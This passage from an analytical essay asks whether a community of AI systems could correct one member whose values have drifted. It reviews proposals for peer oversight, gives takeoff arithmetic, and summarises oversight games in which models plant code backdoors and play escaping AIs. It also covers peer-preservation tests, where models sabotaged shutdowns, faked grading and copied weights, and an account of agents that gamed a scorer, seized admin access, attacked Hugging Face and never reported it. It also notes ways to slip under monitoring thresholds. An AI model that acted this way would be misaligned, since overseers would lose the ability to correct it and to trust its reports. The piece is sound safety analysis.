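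The most detailed reply comes from Mowshowitz (2026), who largely agrees with him. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he thinks many people will doubt the step in which an incident like the Hugging Face attack grows until nobody can reverse it. He finds the step plausible but lists several ways it might fail. The AI might get the reward it wanted and lose interest in further control, or it might decide that the attempt was too risky. People might also notice before the damage became irreversible, although they would still have to stop the system. Mowshowitz also thinks people worry too much that rivals would simply catch up if the top developers paused, but he takes the danger of theft seriously.

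Christiano's scenario also requires an AI that is good enough at politics to divide its opponents but weak enough that they could stop it if they agreed. There may be a period when both are true, but it could be short, and an AI that revealed itself too early would give people the kind of warning Carlsmith hopes for. Governments could also reduce the effect of confusion by agreeing in advance to shut down certain systems in an emergency, whatever its cause. They could then act without first establishing whether an AI or a person was responsible.

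Such an agreement would be harder to keep if acting on it would do great harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers the case in which an AI has taken over the internet and people can regain control only by shutting the internet down. He estimates that this would cost tens of trillions of dollars and that thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains collapsed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. People might hesitate to do it even if they knew exactly what had gone wrong. Longer delays at the earlier stages make removing a system more damaging, because it has had more time to spread. OpenAI, by contrast, could have stopped the Medicare agent in June by ending a single run.

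## Can a community of AIs correct one of its members?

The argument's fifth premise is that peer AIs cannot or will not stop a system whose values have drifted. Speed is one clear advantage peers have over people. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, but another AI could in principle check each of an agent's actions as it happened. Several writers have suggested ways to use this advantage.

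### Proposals for mutual correction

In a 2009 talk, Omohundro relied on a balance of power. He expected AIs in conflict to make themselves so complicated that their rivals would waste resources trying to sense and predict them. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction". Since it wastes everyone's resources, the AIs have a reason to agree on peace instead.

He also thought that weaker AIs might survive alongside somewhat stronger ones, because it is easier to pose a problem than to solve it. For example, adding one binary digit to a secret encryption key takes its owner almost no extra work, but doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. An attacker that becomes twice as capable is therefore no better off. However, this protects only what the key secures, and attackers often find another way in, such as a software flaw or a careless employee. The general argument also assumes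 that solving some problems is much harder than checking their answers. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Omohundro also drew on a result about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Players with limited computing power may be unable to follow such a strategy, and cooperation can then survive. Omohundro suggested in his slides using up the players' processing power on signals to one another. But an AI in a hard takeoff would soon have processing power to spare, so this method would stop working on the member that most needed restraint.

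Hanson would rely on law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares AIs to the inhabitants of a foreign country. Someone retiring abroad might not care much what the locals value, as long as the law protects retirees' lives and savings. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably among far more capable AIs on the same terms, especially if the AIs used the same law among themselves as with people. A reader objected that such a law would need effective ways to prevent anyone from centralizing power. This is the same as Omohundro's limit on individual power, and Hanson's post doesn't say how to enforce it.

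AIs would have more reason to obey the law if it protected them too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law, people and AIs will probably face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, as corporations can. An AI with property would have something to lose if the law broke down, though an AI strong enough to take everything would lose very little. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture announcement, suggests that people value law partly because they have limited memories, show favouritism and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, and that AIs without these limitations have less reason to value it.

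In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science fiction writer David Brin proposes dividing AI into separate, rival individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered identity tied to specific hardware, and people and other AIs could refuse to do business with unregistered AIs. An AI that exposed a peer's bad behaviour would earn more memory, processing power or physical resources. Nobody would have to define bad behaviour in advance. Brin thinks this could keep working as AIs become more intelligent, because the AIs watching them would improve too.

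Brin (2023) agreed with a reader that such a competition needs rules and referees. Brin (2026) still regards reciprocal competition as the only method that has ever tamed human predators, though he admitted in the original essay that he didn't know whether it would work for AIs. One problem is that rewarding informers with processing power makes the best informers stronger, which gradually undermines the equality the scheme depends on. Another is that refusing to trade with an AI only hurts it if it needs to trade.

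The most detailed proposal comes from Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that AGI may first appear as a network of specialized agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. They would have the agents trade in a controlled market, with safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. Three of their measures bear directly on a member that is pulling ahead:

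- Circuit breakers slow or stop activity when it crosses a danger threshold. They might start by limiting a few agents and end by pausing almost the whole market.
- Capability caps isolate agents and restrict their resources if, for example, they monopolize computing power or suddenly do much better on benchmarks.
- Anti-monopoly rules keep any agent, group or owner from gathering too much power and computing capacity.

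These measures are meant to prevent a hard takeoff inside the market, so that the other agents never have to defeat one that has taken off. They depend less on the strength of the other agents than on who controls the infrastructure. They also require a market with borders. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) treats as the default an agent economy that emerges spontaneously and has open borders, so someone would have to build a more closed one deliberately.

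Agents would also have to deposit a bond before doing high-stakes work, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent could gain $1 million through misconduct, would keep the money even if caught, and had a 20% chance of losing its bond. The bond would have to be more than $5 million to make misconduct unprofitable. Bonds may be a practical way to deter fraud, but no bond is large enough to deter an agent that stands to gain control of the market itself.

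### What the peers have to do

Whatever the arrangement, peers can correct a drifted member only if four conditions hold:

1. They detect the change.
2. They recognise it as wrong.
3. They agree to act.
4. Together, they still outweigh the outlier when they act.

If each condition had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all four would hold only 41% of the time.

Hanson's law makes wrongdoing easier to recognise, because peers only have to check whether a member has broken a rule, not whether its values have changed. But a drifted AI could obey every rule until it was strong enough to ignore them. Brin's rewards give peers a reason to look for misconduct and report it. Omohundro's idea of punishing those who fail to punish addresses the temptation to leave enforcement to others. None of these measures helps if the drifted AI has become too strong to stop by the time its peers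 agree.

### How much time numbers buy

Suppose N peers and one outlier start out equally capable, and only the outlier improves. After n doublings, it is 2<sup>n</sup> times as capable as any one peer. If the peers' capabilities simply add up, it matches all of them together when 2<sup>n</sup> = N, so:

doublings needed = log<sub>2</sub>(N)

| Peers | Doublings needed | Time at four months per doubling | Time at one week per doubling |
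|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 days |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 days |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 months | 70 days |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 80 months | 140 days |

The time a community has to correct an outlier grows only logarithmically with the number of peers. Going from ten peers to a thousand gives the community about three times as long. Slowing the outlier from doubling every week to doubling every four months gives it about 17 times as long. With weekly doublings, ten peers have 23 days to detect the change, recognise it as wrong, agree and act, which is less than the 29 days OpenAI spent just investigating the Medicare breach.

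The peers would probably improve too. If the outlier doubles every D months and each peer every P months, the outlier matches them all after:

time = log<sub>2</sub>(N) / (1/D − 1/P)

If the outlier doubles every four months and its peers every eight, the outlier takes twice as long to catch up with their total as it would if they were not growing, or 27 months for ten peers and 80 for a thousand. If the peers double as fast as the outlier, it never catches up. But peers that double every four months gain little time against an outlier that doubles every week. Ten of them would have 25 days instead of 23, and a thousand would have 74 instead of 70.

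An outlier may also start with a lead. With monthly doublings, a four-month lead would make it worth 16 of its peers, so it would outweigh ten of them from the start.

Not every peer has to join in. If half of them stay out, the community loses one doubling, however large it is. If only 100 out of 1,000 take part, the outlier needs 6.6 doublings instead of 10, which still gives the peers 27 months at the slower pace. A community can therefore manage without many of its members if growth is slow. At one week per doubling, the same 100 peers would have 47 days.

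All these figures assume that the AIs' capabilities add up, but whether they do depends on the task. A thousand AIs can guard a thousand computers, but a thousand average chess players voting on each move would probably lose to a grandmaster. If the community's combined capability grew only with the square root of its size, the times in the table would be halved. An outlier might also need to be far stronger than all its peers together to beat them, or it might win while still weaker by attacking before they were ready.

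### The immune response

Goertzel and Pitt thought an "immune response" or social penalties might still work, because one member of a largely homogeneous community might struggle to subvert the resources the others still had.

Resources are the right focus, because a community is hurt much more when an outlier captures a tenth of its members than when those members merely fail to help. Suppose the outlier takes over the computers of 100 of its 1,000 peers and runs copies of itself on them. The original and its 100 copies all improve together, so they need only 3.2 doublings to match the remaining 900 peers. That takes 13 months at four months per doubling, or 22 days at one week per doubling. If the same 100 peers had instead done nothing, the outlier would have needed 9.8 doublings, or 39 months at the slower pace.

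It is less clear that homogeneity makes capture difficult. Members of a uniform community may notice an outlier sooner and agree more quickly on what to do. But if they all run the same software, an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. The Slammer worm could spread quickly because its targets all had the same flaw. An AI attacking its former peers would also know their design because it shares it.

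Goertzel and Pitt compared a distributed AGI to two existing networks. BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, has safeguards against "leechers", who download without contributing much. Bitcoin uses cryptography to let people make payments without a central bank. Both networks stay healthy as long as most of their nodes are "friendly", meaning that they behave as the designers intended. Goertzel and Pitt thought it extremely unlikely, though not impossible, that one individual could gain control of enough of a very large network to disrupt it.

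Bitcoin's security depends on honest participants controlling most of the computing power, however many participants there are. An AI in hard takeoff threatens to break that condition, so the comparison with Bitcoin gives little reason to think the condition would hold in a community of AIs. Any Bitcoin node can also quickly check whether a payment follows the rules, and a BitTorrent client can see whether another client is sending it data, but there is no comparably quick check for whether an AI's values have changed.

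Goertzel and Pitt also wanted an AGI to consult people and other AGIs while it was modifying itself. Peers would then review a change before it took effect instead of fighting the changed system afterward. They accepted that consultation might slow self-improvement, and said an AGI would consult others only if it had a strong built-in motivation to do so. Drift could weaken that motivation too, so the peers might have to treat a failure to consult as a warning in itself.

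### Reading another AI's mind

Goertzel and Pitt thought a community would keep order better if its members could easily inspect much of one another's minds. Their ideal was Cyc, a project that represents knowledge as explicit logical statements in a standard vocabulary, because one copy of Cyc could follow another's reasoning fairly easily. But they noted that most AGI researchers doubted that fully explicit systems could ever become advanced AGIs with a feasible amount of computing power.

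Their own system, OpenCog, combined explicit logic with something closer to a neural network. They planned a mechanism called Psynese to translate one instance's thoughts into another's mental language, but hadn't built it. They expected translation to be difficult because each instance would learn concepts from its own experience, and some might have no compact equivalent in any shared language.

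Drift is seriously hard to detect when the AI whose thinking has changed most, and which its peers most need to understand, is likely to be the hardest to translate. The peers could treat any member they can no longer read with suspicion. But an AI might also become unreadable by improving quickly without any change in its values, so this rule would in practice limit how fast any member could improve.

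Today's leading models are neural networks, which are even less like Cyc than OpenCog was. Tomašev and colleagues report progress in identifying what goes on inside such networks, but say these methods can't yet replace tests of behaviour. Omohundro lists "revealable source code and utility functions" among the technologies a society of AIs would need. For a neural network, most of what could be revealed is billions of numbers, and an AI shown them may not be able to tell what they imply. It would also need to verify that they belonged to the system actually running.

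Openness can also help the outlier. An AI that can read its peers' minds can look for their weaknesses and learn what they regard as suspicious. If it knows that they report any agent making more than 1,000 transactions a minute, it can make 999. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the monitoring system from the agents and keep changing what it measures. That secrecy is hard to combine with Goertzel and Pitt's mutual inspection. The monitoring agents could be allowed to read the others without being readable themselves, but then they would need monitors too.

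### Peers that are too similar or too different

Peers that resemble the outlier are the most likely both to understand it and to share its faults. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that advanced AIs will probably be very similar and may even share most of their trained parameters. He expects many organizations to copy what others have done, even if it has known safety problems. Nearly all of these AIs would then be aligned, meaning that they pursue what people intend, or nearly all misaligned, so an aligned AI would rarely be available to correct a misaligned one.

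One commenter doubted this because they expected developers to use the same algorithms but train their AIs for different tasks, which could give the AIs different goals. Hubinger replied that in a sufficiently general system, such training only changes which task the AI does and doesn't change its underlying goals. The commenter also pointed out that if developers can learn from failures, later AIs need not repeat earlier mistakes.

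How well a community of identical AIs can notice drift depends largely on the cause. If an accident in one AI's history changes its values, unchanged copies of it can judge the change well, because they still have its old values. If the cause is a training method that every member shares, the copies will drift in the same direction and see nothing wrong. Goertzel and Pitt's concession is about the first case, in which a single member changes.

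A made-up example shows how much independence can matter. Suppose each of ten peers has a 30% chance of recognising a certain fault. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one recognises it is about 97%, but if they all think alike, it is still 30%.

But after some peers recognise a fault, the group must still agree to act on it. If action requires six of the ten peers to recognise the fault for themselves, independent peers will act only 5% of the time, while identical ones will still act 30% of the time. Independent peers do better only if those who see the fault can convince the rest. To do that, they need evidence that the others can check, which again raises the difficulty of knowing what another AI is thinking.

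Peers with different values may also disagree about what counts as a fault. Suppose one developer trains its AIs to always keep users' secrets, and another trains its AIs to report serious crimes. If one of the first developer's AIs starts reporting crimes, the others from that developer will consider this drift, but the second developer's AIs may consider it an improvement.

AIs would need to agree on less if they relied on law, as Hanson prefers. He argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that others need only be similar enough to us to use methods such as trade, contracts, law and treaties. For instance, AIs with quite different values could agree not to break into one another's computers, and could act together against any member that did. They would still miss an AI whose values had drifted but that was waiting for a better opportunity to act on them.

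The most promising compromise is probably to build the peers differently but have them enforce the same short list of rules. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want the failures of their layers of defence to be largely uncorrelated. If four layers each miss 10% of attacks, one attack in 10,000 gets past them all when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same attacks. But AIs from different developers may be less independent than they look, because those trained on the outputs of leading developers' models could pick up those models' faults along with their skills.

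### Bargaining at human expense

Peers that could stop an outlier may prefer to make a deal with it. AIs that can inspect one another's code could verify promises that people would have to take on trust, so they might reach agreements with each other more easily than with people. An outlier could offer its peers a share of what people now own. If they accepted, people would face something much like a single powerful AI, even though no AI was far ahead of the others.

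Hubinger thinks such coordination would be easy for very similar AIs, and that it would also remove a source of warning. A misaligned AI might normally act too early, because a rival could act first or its developer could replace it with a system that has other goals. If its rivals and its replacement share its goals, it can wait until they can act together.

AIs might also collude without explicit agreement. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. AIs might similarly learn not to report one another if those that reported others tended to be reported in return.

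One reply is that similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. A commenter on Hubinger's post noted that people are very similar to one another and still fail to coordinate, and that even identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for itself. Such failures make AIs less likely to conspire against people, but also less likely to unite against an outlier. Correction requires AIs to cooperate against an outlier but not against people, and both kinds of cooperation take much the same skills.

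Incentives could favour the first kind of cooperation. Under Brin's scheme, any member of a conspiracy could earn a reward by exposing it. If 100 AIs took part and each had an independent 5% chance of informing on the others, the chance of exposure would be 99.4%, but it would fall to 5% if all 100 made the same decision. Only experiments can show how often real models would inform, and how independently. Tomašev and colleagues also propose searching transaction records for signs of collusion, such as money moving in circles between supposedly independent agents, and confiscating the bonds of those responsible.

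Brin and Hanson also hope that AIs would want to protect a system that protects them. An AI that helped an outlier defeat people might reasonably worry about what the outlier would do next. But AIs could protect themselves with rules that exclude people, as many human societies have excluded outsiders. Hanson hopes that AIs would use the same law with people as among themselves, but somebody has to make sure they do, and that gets harder as people have less to offer.

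Rewards and penalties also work only while people, or AIs they can trust, control them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the AI collective itself could capture the market's central infrastructure, then disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. Omohundro had a similar worry about building such a society. He says in his slides that people will need AIs to design these systems, but will have to trust those AIs. His roadmap starts with hardware and software whose limits people can prove, so they would not have to rely on those AIs' values alone.

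## What happens when AI systems check one another in practice?

Other AI systems can correct a drifting AI only if they are able to detect the drift and willing to act on it. Experiments in which weaker models oversee stronger ones provide some evidence about ability. Evidence about willingness comes from tests in which models could protect one another from shutdown, and from an attack in July 2026 that hundreds of AI agents joined and none reported.

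### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Many plans for keeping advanced AI under control rely on scalable oversight, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works by having language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to prevent some kind of misbehaviour and the other, the Houdini, tries to get away with it.

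Engels and colleagues rated each model twice in every game, once as a Guard and once as a Houdini. They used the Elo system from chess, which converts a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>)

The Guard wins half the time if the two ratings are equal, 36% of the time if the Houdini is 100 points ahead, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800.

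These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They could then see how much a model's skill as a Guard or a Houdini rose with its general ability.

They expected this relationship to have a floor and a ceiling. A model below some level of ability can't play the game at all, and one that already plays perfectly can't improve. They assumed skill rises in a straight line between the two. They found roughly this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. A ceiling would help overseers, because a more intelligent opponent gains nothing against a Guard that already plays perfectly. But no overseer is likely to be perfect at detecting a change in another AI's values.

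The main experiments used four games. In Mafia, five villagers discuss which player is secretly the killer and vote on whom to remove. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite sides of a question. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program in which the Houdini has hidden a harmful function. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates what happens.

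| Game | Who gains from greater general ability | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards (the judges) | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is in general ability. All four rates fall further as the gap grows, although Debate levels off at about 50%, the rate a judge would achieve by guessing.

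The other failures have different causes. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from strong models were no harder to spot than those from weak models. In Wargames, greater ability hardly helped the escaping AI, so oversight's low success rate must come from a game that favours the escaping AI anyway. The narrator may also have affected the results by repeatedly casting the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, as the person the AI was trying to manipulate.

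### What nested oversight gains

The success rates in the table assume nested oversight, in which people trust a weak model to check a slightly stronger one, then trust that one to check the next, and so on up to the strongest. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that maximizes this overall chance.

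Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and each point of general ability adds one point to both kinds of rating. The system to be overseen is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. If that Guard oversees the system directly, it is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. If the gap is split into four steps of 200 points, the Guard wins each step 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time. Splitting the gap into five steps would slightly lower the chance that all succeed, because it adds another step that could fail.

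If Guards have no advantage over equally capable opponents, adding steps lowers the chance that oversight succeeds. Oversight across a gap of 800 Elo points succeeds 1% of the time in one step, but only 0.8% of the time in two steps of 400 points. Under these assumptions, nested oversight improves the odds only in tasks that already favour the overseer.

Takeoff speed affects how far an AI can get ahead of the systems checking it. Suppose each doubling of capability is worth 100 points. A four-month lead is then worth 100 points if capability doubles every four months, and 400 points if it doubles every month. In a game that favours neither side, the weaker system's chance of winning is 36% with a 100-point gap and 9% with a 400-point gap. Nested oversight also needs a trusted system at every level in between. If one AI has jumped 800 points ahead of its community, there may be no trusted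 systems at those levels.

Engels and colleagues also consider oversight that has to succeed repeatedly. If each round had a 1% chance of failing irreversibly, people would have an even chance of still being in control after 69 rounds. Those rounds would take 23 years at one every four months, but only 16 months at one a week.

This is probably the closest measurement of how correction weakens as the capability gap widens, because Engels and colleagues varied the gap and counted how often the weaker side won. But the games are much simpler than real oversight. The backdoors were often obvious to people, whereas a real attacker could spread one across several files. A model that plays an escaping AI well in a story might not be able to escape. The Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to, so the games don't measure how well a Guard would detect a model whose values had changed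 in training. The researchers also played only single steps and calculated the nested results by assuming the steps were independent. In a real chain, one overseer's mistake could carry over to the next.

In the games, every Guard also has the job of catching the Houdini and has no reason to let it go, whereas a real peer might have other priorities.

### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where another AI faced shutdown. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down a peer AI.

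All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They introduced deliberate errors into their work, changed settings to disable the shutdown, pretended to comply, or tried to copy the peer's trained parameters to another computer. Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting peers. The models learned about the peer only from documents they came across during the task.

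In one of the tests, which closely resembles mutual correction, a model had to grade a peer's performance. According to Fortune, it sometimes pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching, then altered the scores when it thought they weren't. A developer relying on such a grader would get honest reports mainly when the developer could check them.

Rates of peer-preservation varied widely with the model and its history with the peer, reaching 99% in some cases. The Lifeboat Foundation's summary of the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown of an uncooperative peer about 15% of the time, but did so almost every time for a cooperative one. This is a problem for a community of AIs, because its members would work together every day and so build the kind of history that made tampering more common. A drifting AI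 could also make its peers more likely to protect it by deliberately being helpful to them.

It is unclear why models do this. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or something like solidarity among AIs. Models might also have learned from human writing to protect others. Training that discourages models from destroying things could produce some of the same behaviour.

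A replication posted on LessWrong, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, makes solidarity among AIs look less likely. It confirmed the main findings in five of the models, but found no significant difference between protecting an AI from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired. Among the Qwen3.5 models, larger ones generally protected peers less, though the decline wasn't steady.

A grader that raises a peer's scores leaves the peer's faults uncorrected whatever its motive, but the motive matters in more serious cases. An AI that dislikes harming anyone might be more willing than one that sides with other AIs to stop a peer that was about to hurt people. These tests can't show what an AI would do in that case, because they set a peer's survival against a user's instructions, not against human lives.

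### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on how AIs treat misbehaving peers outside a staged scenario comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

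OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which they hadn't intended. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board they set up.

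The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they spent most of their effort finding out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They targeted Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR believes that OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get past.

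The attack was part of a longer sequence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, traces its origins to 7 May, and the METR report covers most of what followed:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May | The origins of the breach, during OpenAI's internal tests of an unreleased model |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, which they were also using to leave messages |
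| 4–6 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI investigated and replaced the system, erasing the messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarted its tests, and agents set up new message boards within a day |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked out the rest |
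| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published their reports |

OpenAI had seen part of the problem before the attack and tried to correct it by erasing the messages, but this didn't change the models' tendency to look for one another. On 8 July, two groups of agents started separate message boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second had no information about the first.

No agent ended the attack. METR doesn't know why so many agents stopped on 12 July, but thinks something external shut them down. OpenAI didn't yet know its agents were responsible. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

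### Did any agent object?

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, which cover nearly all the activity on the main message board, and found only a few objections:

- One agent recognised another agent's activity as malicious and decided not to take part.
- One agent realised that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and held back for ethical reasons, but went on using its stolen access.
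- One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed.
- Between three and six agents considered telling a human about the hacking or other unwanted behaviour. None did.

Some of the agents that considered reporting decided it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority. One posted a call for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

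In the veto, an agent consulted its peers before acting, as Goertzel and Pitt had hoped an AGI would, and a single objection stopped it. But METR thinks the agent that objected probably took part in the attack too. That agent objected to one method, not to the attack itself.

Peers have to detect a problem, recognise it as wrong, agree to act, and still be strong enough to succeed. The agents often did the first two. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. They joined anyway, and the number of others taking part seems to have encouraged them. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", one wrote. On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

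The agents probably did not join mainly out of loyalty to other AIs. METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 wanted to help their peers or the group, though nobody checked these classifications in detail. Even an agent that feels no loyalty to its peers has little reason to stop them from getting something it also wants.

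The silence is also hard to explain if the agents decided independently. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 0.25% chance of telling a human, the chance of at least one report would have been 95%. Perhaps the true chance per agent was even lower, but the agents' decisions were probably far from independent. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same developer. They had similar tasks and read the same messages. Brin hoped that members of a conspiracy would inform on one another for a reward. These agents had no reward to gain by reporting, so the attack didn't test his scheme.

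The participation rate probably exaggerates how readily AIs would join such an attack. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the main message board, and those that found it were usually already looking for a way to cheat. METR reports a researcher's comment that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails in OpenAI's public products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

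Goertzel and Pitt feared that peers would be too weak to stop a member in hard takeoff, but these agents were similar in ability and still barely tried to stop one another. This is evidence for the second half of the premise about peers, that they will not act even when they can. It is much weaker evidence about a community in which one member drifts and the rest keep their old values, because these agents shared the same fault from the beginning.

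Christiano and Wiblin say the attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to gain full control. This fits METR's finding that the agents often tried to get past automated security checks but very rarely wrote about hiding from people. A human who had read the messages in time could have learned a great deal.

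### An investigation that relied on one of the suspects

Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, since many were millions of words long. METR therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. This went better than the first case of AI systems checking one another, but it still had problems.

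The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and that analyst said the first might have made the behaviour sound *more* worrying than it was, because the other agents had approved it.

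METR saw no evidence that the AI analysts lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. It thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but says an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available without AI. So even with no capability gap between the AIs, the human investigators had to rely heavily on analysts they didn't fully trust.

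The investigation was also limited to dates that OpenAI set and seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong post about the report, criticised these terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. The limits matter for judging the agents' willingness, because METR could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have joined in something worse.

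### The rules the agents made for themselves

OpenAI instructed the agents to use only one specified weakness in each task. The agents on the message board largely abandoned that rule, but within days they had made their own rules, and METR could trace how some of those rules spread.

An agent created the first private mailbox on 9 July, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, a different agent created another, apparently without knowing about the first, and agents with the same task sent messages to it. About eight hours after that, an agent looked at a third mailbox minutes after its creation and copied the idea, creating a mailbox that eventually received 124 entries. Similar models can therefore develop the same behaviour independently or learn it from one another, which makes it harder to tell whether the behaviour is spreading.

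The agents also had words for claiming a shared resource, asking others to wait, and vetoing a plan. These conventions worked unevenly. One agent found that a shared file had disappeared while its owner was silent. It looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the group about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Others ignored requests to wait or overwrote one another's work.

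After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could confirm who had sent them. At least 19 agents posted the keys needed for this, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. But at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Agents that found the message board after the group adopted the practice took it up too. Four days of messages can't show how long such practices would last, or whether they would survive if the agents' values or abilities changed.

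Most of these rules protected the group's work, and the agents could pressure a member that hesitated. Some experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail its own task, and organisers looked for volunteers with little time left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it that the results would "save hundreds" and asked it to keep its promise. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" was against taking part but that fairness required it, and it appears to have agreed. In effect, the community was correcting a member that had strayed from the group's goal of cheating on OpenAI's test.

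## Does a slow takeoff make correction work?

During the attack on Hugging Face, no agent outgrew the others, but they did very little to correct one another. A slow takeoff might therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, though there are good reasons to expect it to help.

### What extra time allows

A slow takeoff gives people time to try correcting the system more than once. Suppose a takeoff consists of ten doublings of capability, and each correction takes 84 days, the usual figure for the delay after the Medicare breach. At four months per doubling, people can complete 14 corrections in a row and learn from each. At one week per doubling, the takeoff ends after 70 days, before they finish the first correction.

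Sotala and Yampolskiy say a soft takeoff might also allow "incremental machine ethics", in which developers solve problems as they arise and don't need a complete theory of human values beforehand. That would help a great deal, because every moral theory so far seems to have bad consequences when a powerful machine applies it literally. In one of their examples, a machine that maximizes the satisfaction of human preferences alters people's brains to make their preferences easier to satisfy. In a soft takeoff, developers might catch a weak system proposing something like this and change its goal before it could act.

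In a slow takeoff, peers would also stay closer in ability, because the leader would go through fewer doublings in the time it is ahead. The gap could still be dangerous. Kokotajlo thought one company might gain a decisive advantage even in a takeoff lasting several years.

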